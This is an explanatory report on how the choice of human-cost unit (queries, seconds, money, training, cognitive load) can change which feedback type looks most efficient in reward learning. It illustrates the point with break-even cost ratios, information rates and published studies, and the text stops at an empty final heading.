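# Choosing the unit of human cost when comparing feedback types for reward learning

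## What does it mean to compare feedback types by their human cost?

In reward learning, a machine learning system uses people's feedback to estimate what they want. The estimate is a reward function, which assigns a number to each way the system could behave, with higher numbers for better behaviour. Standard optimisation methods can then search for behaviour that scores well. People can, for example, show the system what to do, pick the better of two attempts, mark an attempt out of ten, rank several attempts, or step in and fix one. Researchers often claim that one feedback type is more efficient than another, meaning that it yields a better reward function for the same human cost. Such a claim depends on what they counted as cost, and changing the unit can reverse the ranking.

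### A reward function and the evidence for it

A robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table, past an open laptop and a person. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use this task to test how a robot can learn from people. The arm should keep the cup upright, stay low over the table, and keep away from both the laptop and the person. Each of these wishes becomes a feature, a quantity that a computer can calculate at every moment of the movement. The reward of a whole path is then a weighted sum:

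R(path) = w₁ × distance to laptop + w₂ × distance to person + w₃ × height above table + w₄ × uprightness of cup

Each feature is a total over every moment of the path, and w₃ is negative because lower values of the third feature are better. The robot can calculate the features but lacks the weights. Most people could recognise a bad trade-off when they saw one, but few could write down how much extra clearance from the laptop would justify tilting the cup by one more degree.

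Designers can guess the weights, and in simple tasks a guess may be good enough. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) collects cases in which a hand-written reward went wrong. In one, an agent quit a game early because quitting avoided the negative rewards still to come. If the weight on the laptop is too large, the arm might swing so wide that it brushes the person.

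The alternative is to treat what people do as evidence about the weights. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a general recipe for this. They read each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, and they assume that people choose better options more often, though not always:

P(person chooses c) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of option c, the sum runs over every option c′ in the set, and β describes how reliable the person is. The person chooses at random when β = 0 and almost always picks the best option when β is very large.

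An invented example shows how one answer shifts the estimate. Suppose there are two equally probable candidate reward functions. Under candidate A, laptop clearance matters a great deal, so a wide path scores 2 and a direct path scores 0. Under candidate B, it barely matters, so the wide path scores 0 and the direct path scores 1. With β = 1, a person would pick the wide path about 88% of the time if their preferences match A and about 27% of the time if they match B. If the person picks the wide path, Bayes's rule raises the probability of A from 50% to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 77%. Real systems make the same kind of update over a continuous range of weights. They can also combine feedback types, as *MAVRL* (2026) does, because each type needs only its own formula for how probable the feedback is under a given reward.

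### What the person sees and does

In a **demonstration**, the person sees the arm's starting position, knows where the cup has to go, and guides the arm there by hand or with a controller. Jeon and colleagues treat this as a choice among every path the person could have demonstrated, even though nobody shows the person those paths. If the person swung wide only because the laptop's lid blocked their elbow, a learner that assumes a free choice among all paths will draw the wrong conclusion.

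A **pairwise comparison** requires much less movement. The system displays two finished paths, and the person watches both and picks the better one. Those two paths are the only options. Merker and colleagues animate the paths on a screen because having a real arm carry out arbitrary movements would be unsafe.

For a **rating**, the person watches one path and gives it a score. In Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-Blender*,

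 an interface for experiments on feedback, the person does this by moving a slider, which the experimenter can set to two positions or to many. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a rating on a two-point scale. There is no second path to look at, but the person has to carry some standard in their head for what a seven means.

A **ranking** puts several paths in order from best to worst. People rank paths in the same interface by dragging and dropping them, and a ranking of two paths is a pairwise comparison. To learn from longer lists, *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) models the person as choosing the best item from the full list, then the best of what remains, and so on. The paper works with words and images, but the model also applies to paths.

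A **correction** starts from a path already under way. The person sees the arm drift towards the laptop as it carries the cup, and pushes it aside. Jeon and colleagues treat all the pushes the person could have given at that moment as the options. A push changes the arm's position at only one instant, so the learner first works out a smooth path through the new position, then assigns a reward to that whole path. In another version, the person supplies an improved path, and the learner treats it as the winner of a comparison with the original.

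These definitions don't specify who starts the exchange. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) separates feedback that a person gives on request from feedback that a person volunteers. It points out that volunteering takes extra attention, because the person has to notice when feedback is worth giving. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around this difference in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their participants sorted crates in a virtual workshop and judged, thumbs up or thumbs down, whether a robot kept enough distance from others. One group saw a prompt after every third crate that the robot took to the conveyor belt, while the other group opened the feedback panel whenever they liked. Both groups gave the same type of feedback, but the second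 group also had to decide when to give it.

### Cost on the horizontal axis

Researchers usually show efficiency with a learning curve, which plots performance against human cost. To measure performance on the coffee task, Merker and colleagues use the learner's current estimate of the weights to pick the 20 highest-scoring paths from a set that the learner has not trained on. They then average the true reward of those paths and scale the average by the range of true rewards in the set. They measure human cost by the number of comparisons the person has answered.

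This calculation needs the true weights, which is a problem when the teacher is a real person with their own preferences. Merker and colleagues avoid this problem by assigning the goal. They told participants the four objectives and showed them three good paths before the questions began. The score therefore measures how well people can convey a goal that someone else chose, which may be easier or harder than conveying their own.

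A reader can compare two learning curves at a fixed cost, such as ten comparisons, and see which is higher. An equally valid method is to fix the performance and see which curve reaches it at the lower cost. If the curves cross, the answer depends on the budget or the target.

Efficiency in this sense is different from how much a feedback type could reveal if people gave unlimited feedback. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) contains propositions about that limit, which describe the reward functions that remain possible once the learner has every constraint a feedback type can supply. These propositions don't account for human cost, so they can't be used to decide which type a person with 15 minutes should use.

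Choosing a unit of human cost means choosing the horizontal axis of the graph used to compare feedback types. Suppose a graph plots demonstrations and comparisons as separate curves against the number of requests. Changing the axis to seconds multiplies each horizontal position on a curve by the average time that type of request takes. The heights stay the same, but if a demonstration takes longer than a comparison, the demonstration curve stretches further to the right. Time that people spend before the first request, such as on instruction, shifts the whole curve to the right without stretching it.

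### Queries, oracles and matched budgets

A **query** is one request to a person for one piece of feedback, whatever its length or difficulty. Guiding a robot arm across a table answers one query, and so does comparing two short animations. Volunteered feedback doesn't fit this definition well because nobody requested it, and studies that allow it usually count the pieces of feedback instead. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of robots that learn from human feedback and found that the measure of feedback behaviour reported most often was the number of data points.

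Many experiments have no person in them at all. Kaufmann and colleagues use the word "oracle" for whatever answers the queries, including a human labeller. A **simulated oracle** is a program that answers queries from a known reward function in place of a person. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, describe how to build one for several feedback types:

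- For a rating, the program adds up the true reward over a stretch of behaviour, giving less weight to later steps, and checks which of ten equal bands the total falls into.
- For a comparison, it picks the stretch with the higher reward and discards pairs that are nearly tied.
- For a correction, it returns the simulation to the start of the stretch, lets an expert policy (a program already trained to do the task well) take over, and keeps the result only if it scores higher than the original.
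- For a demonstration, it uses the expert's behaviour on its own, without reference to the original attempt.

A program of this kind makes errors in judging a path only if someone builds them in. Metz and colleagues add random noise to the rewards that determine the answers. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, provides simulated teachers with a range of built-in irrationalities. Such noise can imitate human error, but it does not create a human cost, because a program does not get tired or find steering a cup around a laptop more of a strain than moving a slider.

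In a **query-matched comparison**, each feedback type receives the same number of queries. Metz and colleagues, for example, used datasets of 10,000 items for each type. This design is easy to run and repeat, and it measures how much the learner gains from one more item of a given type. In a **time-matched comparison**, each feedback type receives the same amount of human time. An experimenter might give every participant ten minutes to demonstrate and ten minutes to compare, then see which feedback produces the better reward function. Experimenters can measure the time with a clock or estimate it. With a simulated oracle, there is no person to time, so researchers must use imputed time, which they calculate from an assumed number of seconds per query.

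### The candidate units

Queries are the natural unit for testing whether a new algorithm chooses better queries than an old one. If both algorithms use pairwise comparisons of similar length, the human cost per query is roughly the same, so counting queries is enough.

For someone teaching a robot at home, who has perhaps ten minutes, the time spent answering questions matters more than the number of questions. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues note that in many applications the aim is to reduce something other than the number of queries, such as response time or mental effort. When they choose queries by cost, they define cost as the expected seconds per query.

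Money is the unit of human cost for a laboratory that pays annotators for feedback. The amount depends on how long the work takes and who does it. A programmer judging code usually costs more per hour than a crowd worker judging whether a cup looks level.

Annotator training is the time and money spent preparing people to give useful answers. Whether a laboratory should pay for it depends partly on how many queries will follow, since training is largely a fixed cost. The household user also goes through a little training when learning to guide the arm without spilling the coffee.

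Cognitive load is the share of a person's limited working memory that a task takes up. In their taxonomy of feedback, Metz and colleagues group it with time under "ease" and suggest measuring it with questionnaires or, less directly, with response times. It might guide the choice of feedback type when someone has to answer a robot's questions while cooking or judge its movements while sorting crates, because even a question that takes only a few seconds can come at a bad moment.

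## How can a change of unit reverse which feedback type wins?

Suppose a person could teach the coffee-carrying arm to the same standard with 10 demonstrations or 40 comparisons. Demonstrations are four times as efficient if we count queries. But if a demonstration takes a minute and a comparison takes ten seconds, the demonstrations take 600 seconds and the comparisons take 400, so comparisons are more efficient if we count time.

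### The break-even cost ratio

Let n_f be the number of queries that feedback type f needs to reach a target, and let c_f be its cost per query. The total cost is n_f × c_f. If type A needs fewer queries than type B, A still loses when n_A × c_A is greater than n_B × c_B, which rearranges to:

c_A / c_B > n_B / n_A

The right-hand side is the **break-even cost ratio**. It is 40 / 10 = 4 in the invented example, so demonstrations win if each one costs less than four comparisons. The two types would tie at 40 seconds per demonstration, and demonstrations would lose at 60 seconds.

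When the unit is the query, both types cost 1 per query, so the type that needs fewer queries always wins. When the unit is seconds or dollars, the costs per query can differ, and the ranking reverses once their ratio passes the break-even ratio. Readers of a query-matched comparison can calculate the break-even ratio from the query counts alone, even if a simulated oracle gave all the answers. If comparisons needed 50 times as many queries as demonstrations, each demonstration would have to take more than 50 times as long as a comparison to reverse the result. If comparisons needed only 1.5 times as many, a much smaller difference in time could reverse it, so the result means little until someone has timed both types.

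The formula treats c_f as a constant average, although some queries of a given type take longer than others. It also leaves out fixed costs such as instruction.

Wilber, Kwak and Belongie (2014), in *Cost-Effective HITs for Relative Similarity Comparisons*, found such a reversal while collecting judgements about which foods taste alike. Their learner used triplets, statements that food a is more similar to b than to c. Researchers can show a worker three images and ask whether a is more similar to b or to c, which yields one triplet. They can also show one image beside a grid of 16 and ask for the four most similar. Each of the four chosen images then counts as more similar than each of the 12 others, so one screen yields 4 × 12 = 48 triplets.

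Single questions won when the results were compared per triplet, but the grid won per screen and per dollar. The learner's map of the foods improved faster with randomly drawn triplets than with the same number of grid triplets, partly because some images appear in grid answers much more often than others. However, $5.10 paid for 408 grid screens, which produced 19,199 triplets, and would have paid for only 408 single triplets. A single triplet therefore cost about 47 times as much as a grid triplet, and its better quality did not come close to offsetting the higher cost.

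In the human experiment, measuring cost in dollars favored the grid more than measuring time would have. Wilber and colleagues paid the same per screen whatever the size of the grid, although larger grids took workers longer, so their dollar axis is in effect a count of screens. They also couldn't afford to collect the single triplets from workers, so they drew them from a map built from all the grid answers. With a cost ratio of 47, neither point is likely to change the winner.

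### Fixed targets and fixed budgets

The break-even ratio applies to a **fixed target**, a set level of performance that each feedback type has to reach. With a **fixed budget**, the experimenter gives each type the same budget B, which covers B / c_f queries of type f.

These invented figures, which show how well the arm performs after each number of queries, give two learning curves that cross:

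| Queries answered | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 15% |
| 5 | 70% | 25% |
| 10 | 76% | 40% |
| 25 | 78% | 70% |
| 50 | 79% | 85% |

Suppose a demonstration takes 60 seconds and a comparison takes 12. In two minutes, a person can give 2 demonstrations, which reach 50%, or answer 10 comparisons, which reach 40%. In five minutes, 5 demonstrations and 25 comparisons both reach 70%. In ten minutes, 10 demonstrations reach 76% and 50 comparisons reach 85%.

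The curves cross at five minutes if we measure time, and somewhere between 25 and 50 queries of each type if we count queries. An experimenter who gave each type the same number of queries and stopped at 25 would report that demonstrations win at every budget, but a household user with ten minutes to spare would do better with the other type of feedback.

The break-even ratio also depends on the target. For a target of 70%, it is 25 / 5 = 5. This equals the ratio of the two times, so the two types tie at five minutes. For a target of 78%, demonstrations need 25 queries and comparisons need fewer than 50, so the ratio is below 2 and demonstrations lose by a wide margin. A claim that one type is "five times as efficient" is therefore incomplete without the target.

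When cost is counted in queries, the best feedback type can also change as the number of queries grows. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* measures feedback by how few reward functions remain consistent with it. In a small grid world, with five queries of each type, demonstrations left the fewest. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the fewest, followed by corrections, and demonstrations came third of the four types. A demonstration is treated as better than every alternative from the same starting point, so it supplies many constraints, while a comparison supplies one. Unlike demonstrations, though, comparisons can relate any two paths, including two mediocre ones with different starting points. The analysis assumes a teacher who never makes a mistake, so the ranking might change at a different number of queries for real people.

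### A word classifier, counted in queries and in seconds

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues measured both quantities in the calculation, the number of queries and the seconds per query. Their learner is a classifier rather than a reward model, and it sorts words into positive ones, such as "healthy", and negative ones, such as "scary". Like the learner in the coffee task, it estimates the weights in a weighted sum and assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the option with the higher score. The calculation therefore applies to reward learning too, but the measured times don't, because reading four words is very different from watching four robot movements.

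The classifier represents each word as 300 numbers from a standard embedding, which places words with related meanings close together, plus a constant. It has to learn 301 weights. It can learn them from three kinds of query:

- **Label:** the person says whether one word is positive or negative.
- **Selection:** the person picks the most positive word from a set, or the most negative, and labels it.
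- **Ranking:** the person puts a whole set in order and marks where the positive words end and the negative ones begin.

In every case the learner chose the words expected to be most informative, and a simulated oracle, not a person, answered the queries that trained the classifier. For each word in a query, the oracle drew a random score from a distribution with the same average and spread as the word's earlier crowdsourced ratings, then labelled, selected or ranked the words by score. Its answers therefore vary in the way that people's opinions of a word vary.

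The times came from a separate experiment on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. The 101 participants lived in Britain or the United States, had English as their primary language and had completed a degree. Each answered 20 selection queries and 20 ranking queries, along with some easy ones that served as attention checks. After exclusions, the data covered 83 people for selection and 63 for ranking. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the response times for each type, where S is the number of words in the set:

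selection time = 4.01 + 0.63 × S seconds

ranking time = −0.32 + 4.41 × S seconds

An extra word costs about seven times as much when the person has to rank the set as when they have to pick from it. For four words, the lines give about 6.5 seconds for a selection and 17.3 seconds for a ranking. Multiplying these times by the number of queries needed for 75% accuracy gives the following totals:

| Query | Queries needed | Seconds per query | Total seconds |
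|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 4.37 | about 5,700 |
| Select from four words | 468 | 6.53 | about 3,060 |
| Rank four words | 191 | 17.32 | about 3,310 |

Ranking wins clearly by count, with 191 queries against 468 for selection. Selection wins narrowly by time, at about 51 minutes against 55, because a ranking takes 2.65 times as long as a selection, which is above the break-even ratio of 468 / 191 = 2.45. Labelling comes last in both units. A ranking takes about four times as long as a label, and it would have to take almost seven times as long for labelling to beat ranking on time.

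Selection's four-minute lead over ranking is too small to rely on. The two would tie if people took 16.0 seconds to rank four words instead of 17.3. The query counts are also slightly uncertain, because the paper's table lists 468 for selection and 191 for ranking, while its text gives about 500 and 196. With the counts from the text, the lead shrinks to about two minutes. It grows if the learner picks words at random instead of choosing informative ones. Selection then needs roughly 700 queries (about 76 minutes) and ranking needs 315 (about 91 minutes).

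The time for a label is less certain than the other two. The participants answered only selection and ranking queries, so nobody timed a label on its own. The 4.37-second figure equals the average of the two fitted lines at a set size of one, so it is probably an extrapolation. If people could label a word in less than about 2.3 seconds, labelling would be the fastest way to reach 75% accuracy, and the order by time would be the exact opposite of the order by count. That speed seems possible for someone pressing one of two keys.

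More people were excluded for failing the attention checks on ranking than on selection. If a laboratory also had to pay for the discarded answers, and the excluded people worked at the same speed as everyone else, a usable ranking would cost about 3.5 times as much as a usable selection instead of 2.65 times.

All three totals are imputed times, because they multiply a simulated oracle's query counts by the average time people took to answer. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) recommends measuring actual annotation time, especially when the forms of annotation differ, and notes that this requires real annotators instead of simulations. The Prolific experiment measured how long people take to rank four words, but not whether they would still rank them carefully after 50 minutes.

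### Bits per second

Finding the best feedback type by running each one until it reaches a target takes a lot of resources. A learner can instead estimate how useful a query will be before asking it. **Information gain** is the expected reduction in the learner's uncertainty from an answer, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities.

The earlier choice between a wide path and a direct path shows how to calculate information gain. The learner starts with two equally probable reward functions, A and B, so its uncertainty is one bit. If the person picks the wide path, the probability of A rises to 77% and 0.78 bits of uncertainty remain. If the person picks the direct path, the probability of A falls to 14% and 0.58 bits remain. The learner expects these answers with probabilities of 57% and 43%, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.70 bits and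 the information gain is 0.30 bits. With a perfectly reliable person, the gain would have been the full bit.

Dividing by cost gives the **information rate**:

R = expected information gain / expected cost

If the comparison takes ten seconds, its rate is 0.03 bits per second. Suppose reaching the target requires removing K bits of uncertainty, and each query of type f removes I_f bits. Then it takes n_f = K / I_f queries, and the total cost is K × c_f / I_f, or K / R_f. The type with the highest rate therefore reaches the target at the lowest cost, and the break-even cost ratio is I_A / I_B. This holds only if a bit is worth the same to the learner whichever feedback type it came from.

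Martín-Urcelay and colleagues use the rate to choose both the type of query and the number of words in it. Recalculating every information gain after each answer would be slow. They noticed that the ratios between the gains of different query types stay roughly constant during learning, so they estimated the ratios from a few calculations and reused them.

For selection, the rate is highest with three words. For ranking, it keeps rising up to ten words, the largest set considered. Counting the possible answers helps explain the difference. Selecting and labelling one of S words has 2 × S possible answers, so it can supply at most 1 + log₂ S bits. Going from three words to ten raises that limit by 67%, from 2.6 to 4.3 bits, but raises the response time by 75%, from 5.9 to 10.3 seconds. Even if every answer were as informative as possible, selection would supply fewer bits per second with ten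 words than with three.

There are (S + 1)! ways to rank S words and mark the dividing line, and the limit on information gained is the base-2 logarithm of that number. The limit is 6.9 bits for four words (the paper's table lists about 4.3, which doesn't match its formula) and 25.3 bits for ten. Going from four words to ten therefore raises the limit by a factor of 3.7 and the time by a factor of 2.5. Real information gains are lower than these limits because people's answers are noisy and partly predictable.

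In the simulations, selecting from ten words reduced the error in the classifier's weights faster per query than selecting from three, but more slowly per second. This is another reversal within a single feedback type. Ranking ten words was ahead both per query and per second, though its lead was smaller per second. However, the Prolific participants never saw more than eight words at once, so the 43.8 seconds for ranking ten is an extrapolation.

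In *Active Ordinal Querying for Tuplewise Similarity Learning* (2019), larger rankings also gave better accuracy for the time spent, here with human answers. More than 7,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, ranked pictures of food by their similarity to a reference picture. The learner chose the pictures by information gain, and each query contained three or five pictures, including the reference. Five-picture queries led to more accurate predictions of held-out answers than three-picture queries, even at the same total response time. In a separate timing experiment, response times rose only modestly up to seven pictures, but queries with more than seven took much more effort.

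Ranking more items can yield more information per second as well as per query, but this depends on how quickly people can use the interface. When Martín-Urcelay and colleagues replaced the measured response times with invented ones and kept the information gains the same, the best query changed from ranking ten words to selecting from two. Redesigning the interface could therefore change which feedback type is most efficient, even if the learning algorithm stays the same.

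The predicted rates also disagree with the total times for four words. With the measured times, ranking has a higher predicted rate than selection at every set size, yet with four words selection reached 75% accuracy in less time. A four-word ranking takes 2.65 times as long as a selection, so a higher rate means that it supplies more than 2.65 times as much information by the learner's estimate. If every bit were equally useful, selection would need more than 2.65 times as many queries as ranking to reach the same accuracy. It needed 2.45 times as many, so a bit from a ranking improved accuracy slightly less than a bit from a selection.

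One plausible reason is that information gain counts everything the learner finds out about the 301 weights, whereas accuracy depends only on which side of the line each word falls on. Learning that "amazing" is more positive than "nice" improves the estimate of the weights but may not change any word's label. The estimates also assume a formula for how people choose, while the simulated answers came from crowdsourced scores that fit the formula only approximately. Either mismatch could explain a gap this small.

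### What the savings look like in each unit

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues report savings of up to 85% in interactions and more than 57% in time, compared with a learner that uses only labels but chooses well which words to query. The 85% comes from ranking four words, which takes 196 queries, compared with about 1,300 for labelling. Measured in seconds, the same rankings save only about 42%, less than the roughly 47% saved by selecting from four words.

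The 57% is larger than either of these, so it must come from some other query. In the abstract, it is the result of the method that maximises the information rate, which suggests that the query was ranking ten words. If so, the 57% depends on two times that nobody measured, one for ranking ten words and one for labelling a single word. The 42% is better to compare with the 85% because both describe the same queries, although the 42% also depends on the unmeasured labelling time.

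They also tested the method on landscape photographs, with a simulated oracle that judged whether each one was beautiful. Reaching 63% accuracy took 84% fewer interactions with rankings of four photographs than with labels. There were no response times for photographs, so the saving in seconds is unknown, but rankings would save time as long as ranking four photographs took less than about six times (1 / 0.16) as long as labeling one.

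## What does a query count measure, and what does it leave out?

When a simulated oracle answers the queries, the query count is usually the only human cost that can be reported. It measures how often the learner asked for feedback, but not how much effort each request would have required from a person.

### Why so many experiments count queries

Metz and colleagues' comparison of six feedback types shows how much human work an oracle can replace. They used ten simulated environments, with five datasets per environment and 10,000 items of each feedback type per dataset, for a total of 3 million items. At five seconds per item, one person would have needed about 4,200 hours to supply them, or roughly two years of full-time work. Metz and colleagues estimate that repeating all their experiments, including the training, takes about 500 hours on one machine with four graphics processors.

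Because simulated answers are easy to get, researchers can also repeat an experiment enough times to average out chance variation. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) used both simulated and human teachers to study how a car could learn someone's preferred driving style. With error-prone simulated teachers, they ran each of two methods 100 times for each of 20 true reward functions, with up to 40 queries per run. These runs used up to 160,000 queries, while the ten human participants answered 400 in total.

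Researchers know an oracle's true reward, so they can score the learned reward against it directly. Basu and colleagues didn't know their human participants' true rewards, so they had to ask them which of two learned driving styles they preferred.

### From a known reward to an answer

Suppose the true rewards of the coffee arm's paths run from 0 to 100, and the oracle judges two paths that score 63 and 58. With ten equal rating bands, it rates the first path 7 and the second 6. In a comparison, it picks the first. Metz and colleagues drop pairs that differ by less than a tenth of the rewards' standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 20, the cutoff is 2 and this pair stays. The query count leaves out the dropped pairs, although a person would have had to watch both paths before calling them a tie.

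A demonstration takes more work, because a formula for scoring paths doesn't produce a path. Metz and colleagues' program runs several expert policies from the same position and keeps the best result, which might score 81. The program treats this result as better than the original path when it is used as a correction, and as better than random behaviour when it is used as a demonstration. The experts are good but not perfect, whereas the ratings and comparisons follow the true reward exactly. Metz and colleagues consider this possible mismatch the biggest limitation of their method.

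Researchers can then add errors. According to Metz and colleagues, the oracle in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), switched 10% of its comparison labels at random. That makes an obvious choice as error-prone as a close one. Metz and colleagues instead add noise to the rewards before the program compares them, so it is more likely to misorder the pair at 63 and 58 than a pair at 90 and 10. They note that this method may underestimate human error, since people also misclick and misunderstand the task.

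The simulated teachers in the B-Pref benchmark imitate several other human habits. They can make occasional mistakes, skip a query when neither clip shows anything worth preferring, or give the end of a clip more weight than its beginning.

Realistic errors are harder to simulate in demonstrations. Metz and colleagues add noise to the positions and actions they have already recorded, without running the movement again. The positions then no longer result from the actions, so the path can be one that no arm could follow. A person who struggles with a controller instead produces a movement that is clumsy but physically possible.

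All these additions change the answers, but each answer still counts as one query. A person who skips a query has already spent time watching both clips, whereas a simulated teacher spends none. The simulated teacher also doesn't improve with practice, so its first demonstration is as good as its hundredth. A researcher could simulate fatigue by making errors increase with the number of queries, but the rate of increase would have to come from experiments with people.

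### What counts as one query?

The query count also depends on how a ranking is counted. If a person ranks four of the arm's paths from best to worst on one screen, that can count as one query or as six pairwise comparisons. A ranking of K items contains K(K − 1) / 2 such comparisons.

Counting a ranking of four paths as six comparisons overstates what the person supplied. If path A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, so the three comparisons between neighbours in the ranking determine the other three. A learner that models the ranking as picking the best path, then the best of the rest, also treats it as three choices. But someone who answered one comparison at a time would need up to five to produce the same ranking, because four answers with two options each can distinguish only 16 of the 24 possible orders.

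The number of paths on display gives yet another count:

| How the person judges four paths | Queries | Paths shown | Pairs put in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking of all four | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Four ratings | 4 | 4 | up to 6 |
| Two separate comparisons | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Six comparisons, one for each pair | 6 | 12 | 6 |

If each path takes five seconds to play, the first three methods involve 20 seconds of viewing and the last involves a minute. Matching ratings and pairwise comparisons by query count therefore gives the pairwise comparisons twice as much viewing time.

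The counting convention can determine which feedback type appears more efficient. Suppose a learner reaches its target with either 20 rankings of four paths or 80 pairwise comparisons. Rankings are four times as efficient per query. But if each ranking counts as six comparisons, the learner used 120 comparisons with rankings, so separate comparisons are more efficient. If we count paths shown, rankings are more efficient again, with 80 paths against 160.

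Demonstrations cause the same problem on a larger scale. Each clip that Metz and colleagues used counts as one item but can last up to 50 steps, each with its own action. Jeon and colleagues also treat a demonstration as a single choice, made from all possible paths. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) instead treats every action as a separate choice, because when the environment behaves partly at random, a person can't select a whole path in advance and has to react as it unfolds. A 50-step demonstration is one choice under the first convention and 50 under the second. Neither number measures effort, since a person guiding an arm makes one continuous movement.

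### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

Jeon and colleagues tested what happens when an algorithm can choose between demonstrations and comparisons. They used 25 × 25 grid worlds, simple maps on which an agent moves from square to square. The reward depended on the red, green and blue values of the squares' colours, and the algorithm had to find the three weights. They trained it on four maps, with ten pairs of start and goal positions on each, and tested what it had learned on four others. They allowed ten queries and averaged the results over 50 true reward functions.

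The simulated answers contained no errors, so each one ruled out every reward function that disagreed with it. The paper recommends choosing queries by information gain, but the experiment used a simpler rule, which was to ask for whichever type would leave fewer candidate reward functions. Demonstrations narrowed the candidates quickly at first and then stopped helping, while comparisons worked more slowly but eventually narrowed them further. The algorithm that could use both needed fewer queries than comparisons alone and had lower regret than demonstrations alone, where regret is the reward lost relative to the best possible behaviour.

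The rule scored comparisons slightly more strictly than demonstrations. It scored a demonstration by the average number of candidates it would leave, but a comparison by the number left after the less helpful of its two possible answers. The difference is small when the algorithm can find a comparison that splits the candidates almost evenly.

A much bigger issue is that a demonstration and a comparison each count as one query. On average, an error-free comparison can rule out at most half of the equally likely candidates. If a first demonstration left one candidate in 16, it would be as informative as four such comparisons (16 = 2⁴), and would be the better choice only if it took less than four times as long as one comparison. The longer demonstrations take relative to comparisons, the earlier the algorithm should switch to comparisons, and it may even need to start with them. Jeon and colleagues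 note that their formula for choosing feedback could include costs such as human time, but the experiment didn't include any.

### Three rankings of the same four types

Larian, Belsare and colleagues, in *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, compared demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops, in which a person halts the robot partway along a path. They also used grid worlds with simulated feedback. They measured performance in three ways and got three different orders:

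| Measure | Amount of feedback | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|
| How few reward functions remain possible | 3 million comparisons; demonstrations from five starting squares | Comparisons, corrections, demonstrations, emergency stops |
| How low the learner can bound its regret | 15 demonstrations; 40 of each other type | Demonstrations, corrections, comparisons, emergency stops |
| How certain the learner is about the reward | About twice as many comparisons as demonstrations | Demonstrations, comparisons, corrections, emergency stops |

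In the first row, demonstrations supplied 500 implied comparisons, against 3 million explicit ones. The grid had only six squares, one of them the goal. The program found the best route from each of the other five and compared each route with 100 random ones. Larian and colleagues also prove that a full set of comparisons leaves fewer possible reward functions than a full set of corrections or emergency stops. But with 3 million comparisons on a six-square grid, the number of queries is no longer a meaningful measure of cost.

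The second row is more useful to someone with limited time. Four demonstrations brought the bound on regret close to zero, while comparisons levelled off above zero within their 40 queries. Comparisons would have needed more than 40 queries to match the demonstrations, so a demonstration would have to take more than 40 / 4 = 10 times as long as a comparison for comparisons to be faster.

That wide margin depends on demonstrations that show the best route. Steering a robot arm with several joints is also much harder than moving through a small grid, so a person's demonstrations in a real task could be slower and worse. Larian and colleagues leave the effort involved to future work, but suggest that emergency stops are easy to give and demonstrations are hard.

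### Six types, 10,000 items each

Metz and colleagues tested feedback types in harder settings, mostly simulated robots learning to run, walk or swim. They trained a reward model on each type, then trained an agent to maximise the learned reward. Other types matched or beat comparisons, the standard choice, across environments. The best results generally came from two types this report has not yet described.

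A **description** assigns a value to a kind of situation instead of a particular path. For example, someone might tell the coffee arm that holding a tilted cup above the laptop is worth −3. A **descriptive preference** says which of two kinds of situation is better. To simulate both, Metz and colleagues sorted every recorded moment into 10,000 groups of similar positions and actions. They averaged the positions and actions in each group and assigned the result the group's average reward.

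This makes one description very different from one rating. A rating gives a single number for up to 50 moments, and the learner must infer which were good. A description directly gives the value of one typical moment. It also summarises about 50 recorded moments, because the dataset contained up to 500,000 moments in 10,000 groups. But a person would have to interpret an averaged set of joint angles and forces, then give it a number. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that real descriptions would be difficult to collect. Descriptions perform best when the six feedback types are compared at equal numbers of queries, but the human effort per query is least certain for descriptions.

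The overall order had exceptions. For example, demonstrations did best in the swimming task. Descriptions also degraded less than ratings and comparisons when Metz and colleagues added noise, although moderate noise sometimes improved the trained agents. They suggest this noise may have kept the learner from relying too heavily on judgments that could have gone either way.

### The assumed error rate can change the order

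Ghosal and colleagues show that an experimenter can change which feedback type is most informative without changing the task or the number of queries. They varied β, the reliability of the simulated person, while keeping it equal for every feedback type. For each value of β, they calculated the information gain of the best available query of each type. Demonstrations supplied the most information when the person was highly reliable, but comparisons supplied more than demonstrations when the person made many errors.

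A small invented example shows why. The learner is choosing between two equally probable reward functions, A and B, and there are 100 possible paths. One path scores 1 under A and 0 under B, another scores 0 under A and 1 under B, and the other 98 score 0 under both. Only the first two paths can help the learner distinguish A from B. A comparison can show the person exactly those two, but someone giving a demonstration might choose any of the 100. At β = 1, they choose one of the useful two only about 4% of the time. At β = 10, they do so more than 99% of the time, and a demonstration is almost as informative as the comparison. There is only one bit to learn here, so the demonstration can't do better. With many candidate reward functions, a reliable demonstration can supply several bits, while a comparison still supplies at most one.

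The right value of β probably differs between feedback types, because controls that make a demonstration harder to give also make it less reliable. Ghosal and colleagues tested this with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations, using deliberately slippery controls, and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. Estimating each person's reliability from their other answers improved learning from demonstrations. It made little difference for comparisons, because people already answered those almost perfectly. The experiment covered differences in error rates, but Ghosal and colleagues say they ignored the time and mental effort each query took.

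### Matching counts with real people

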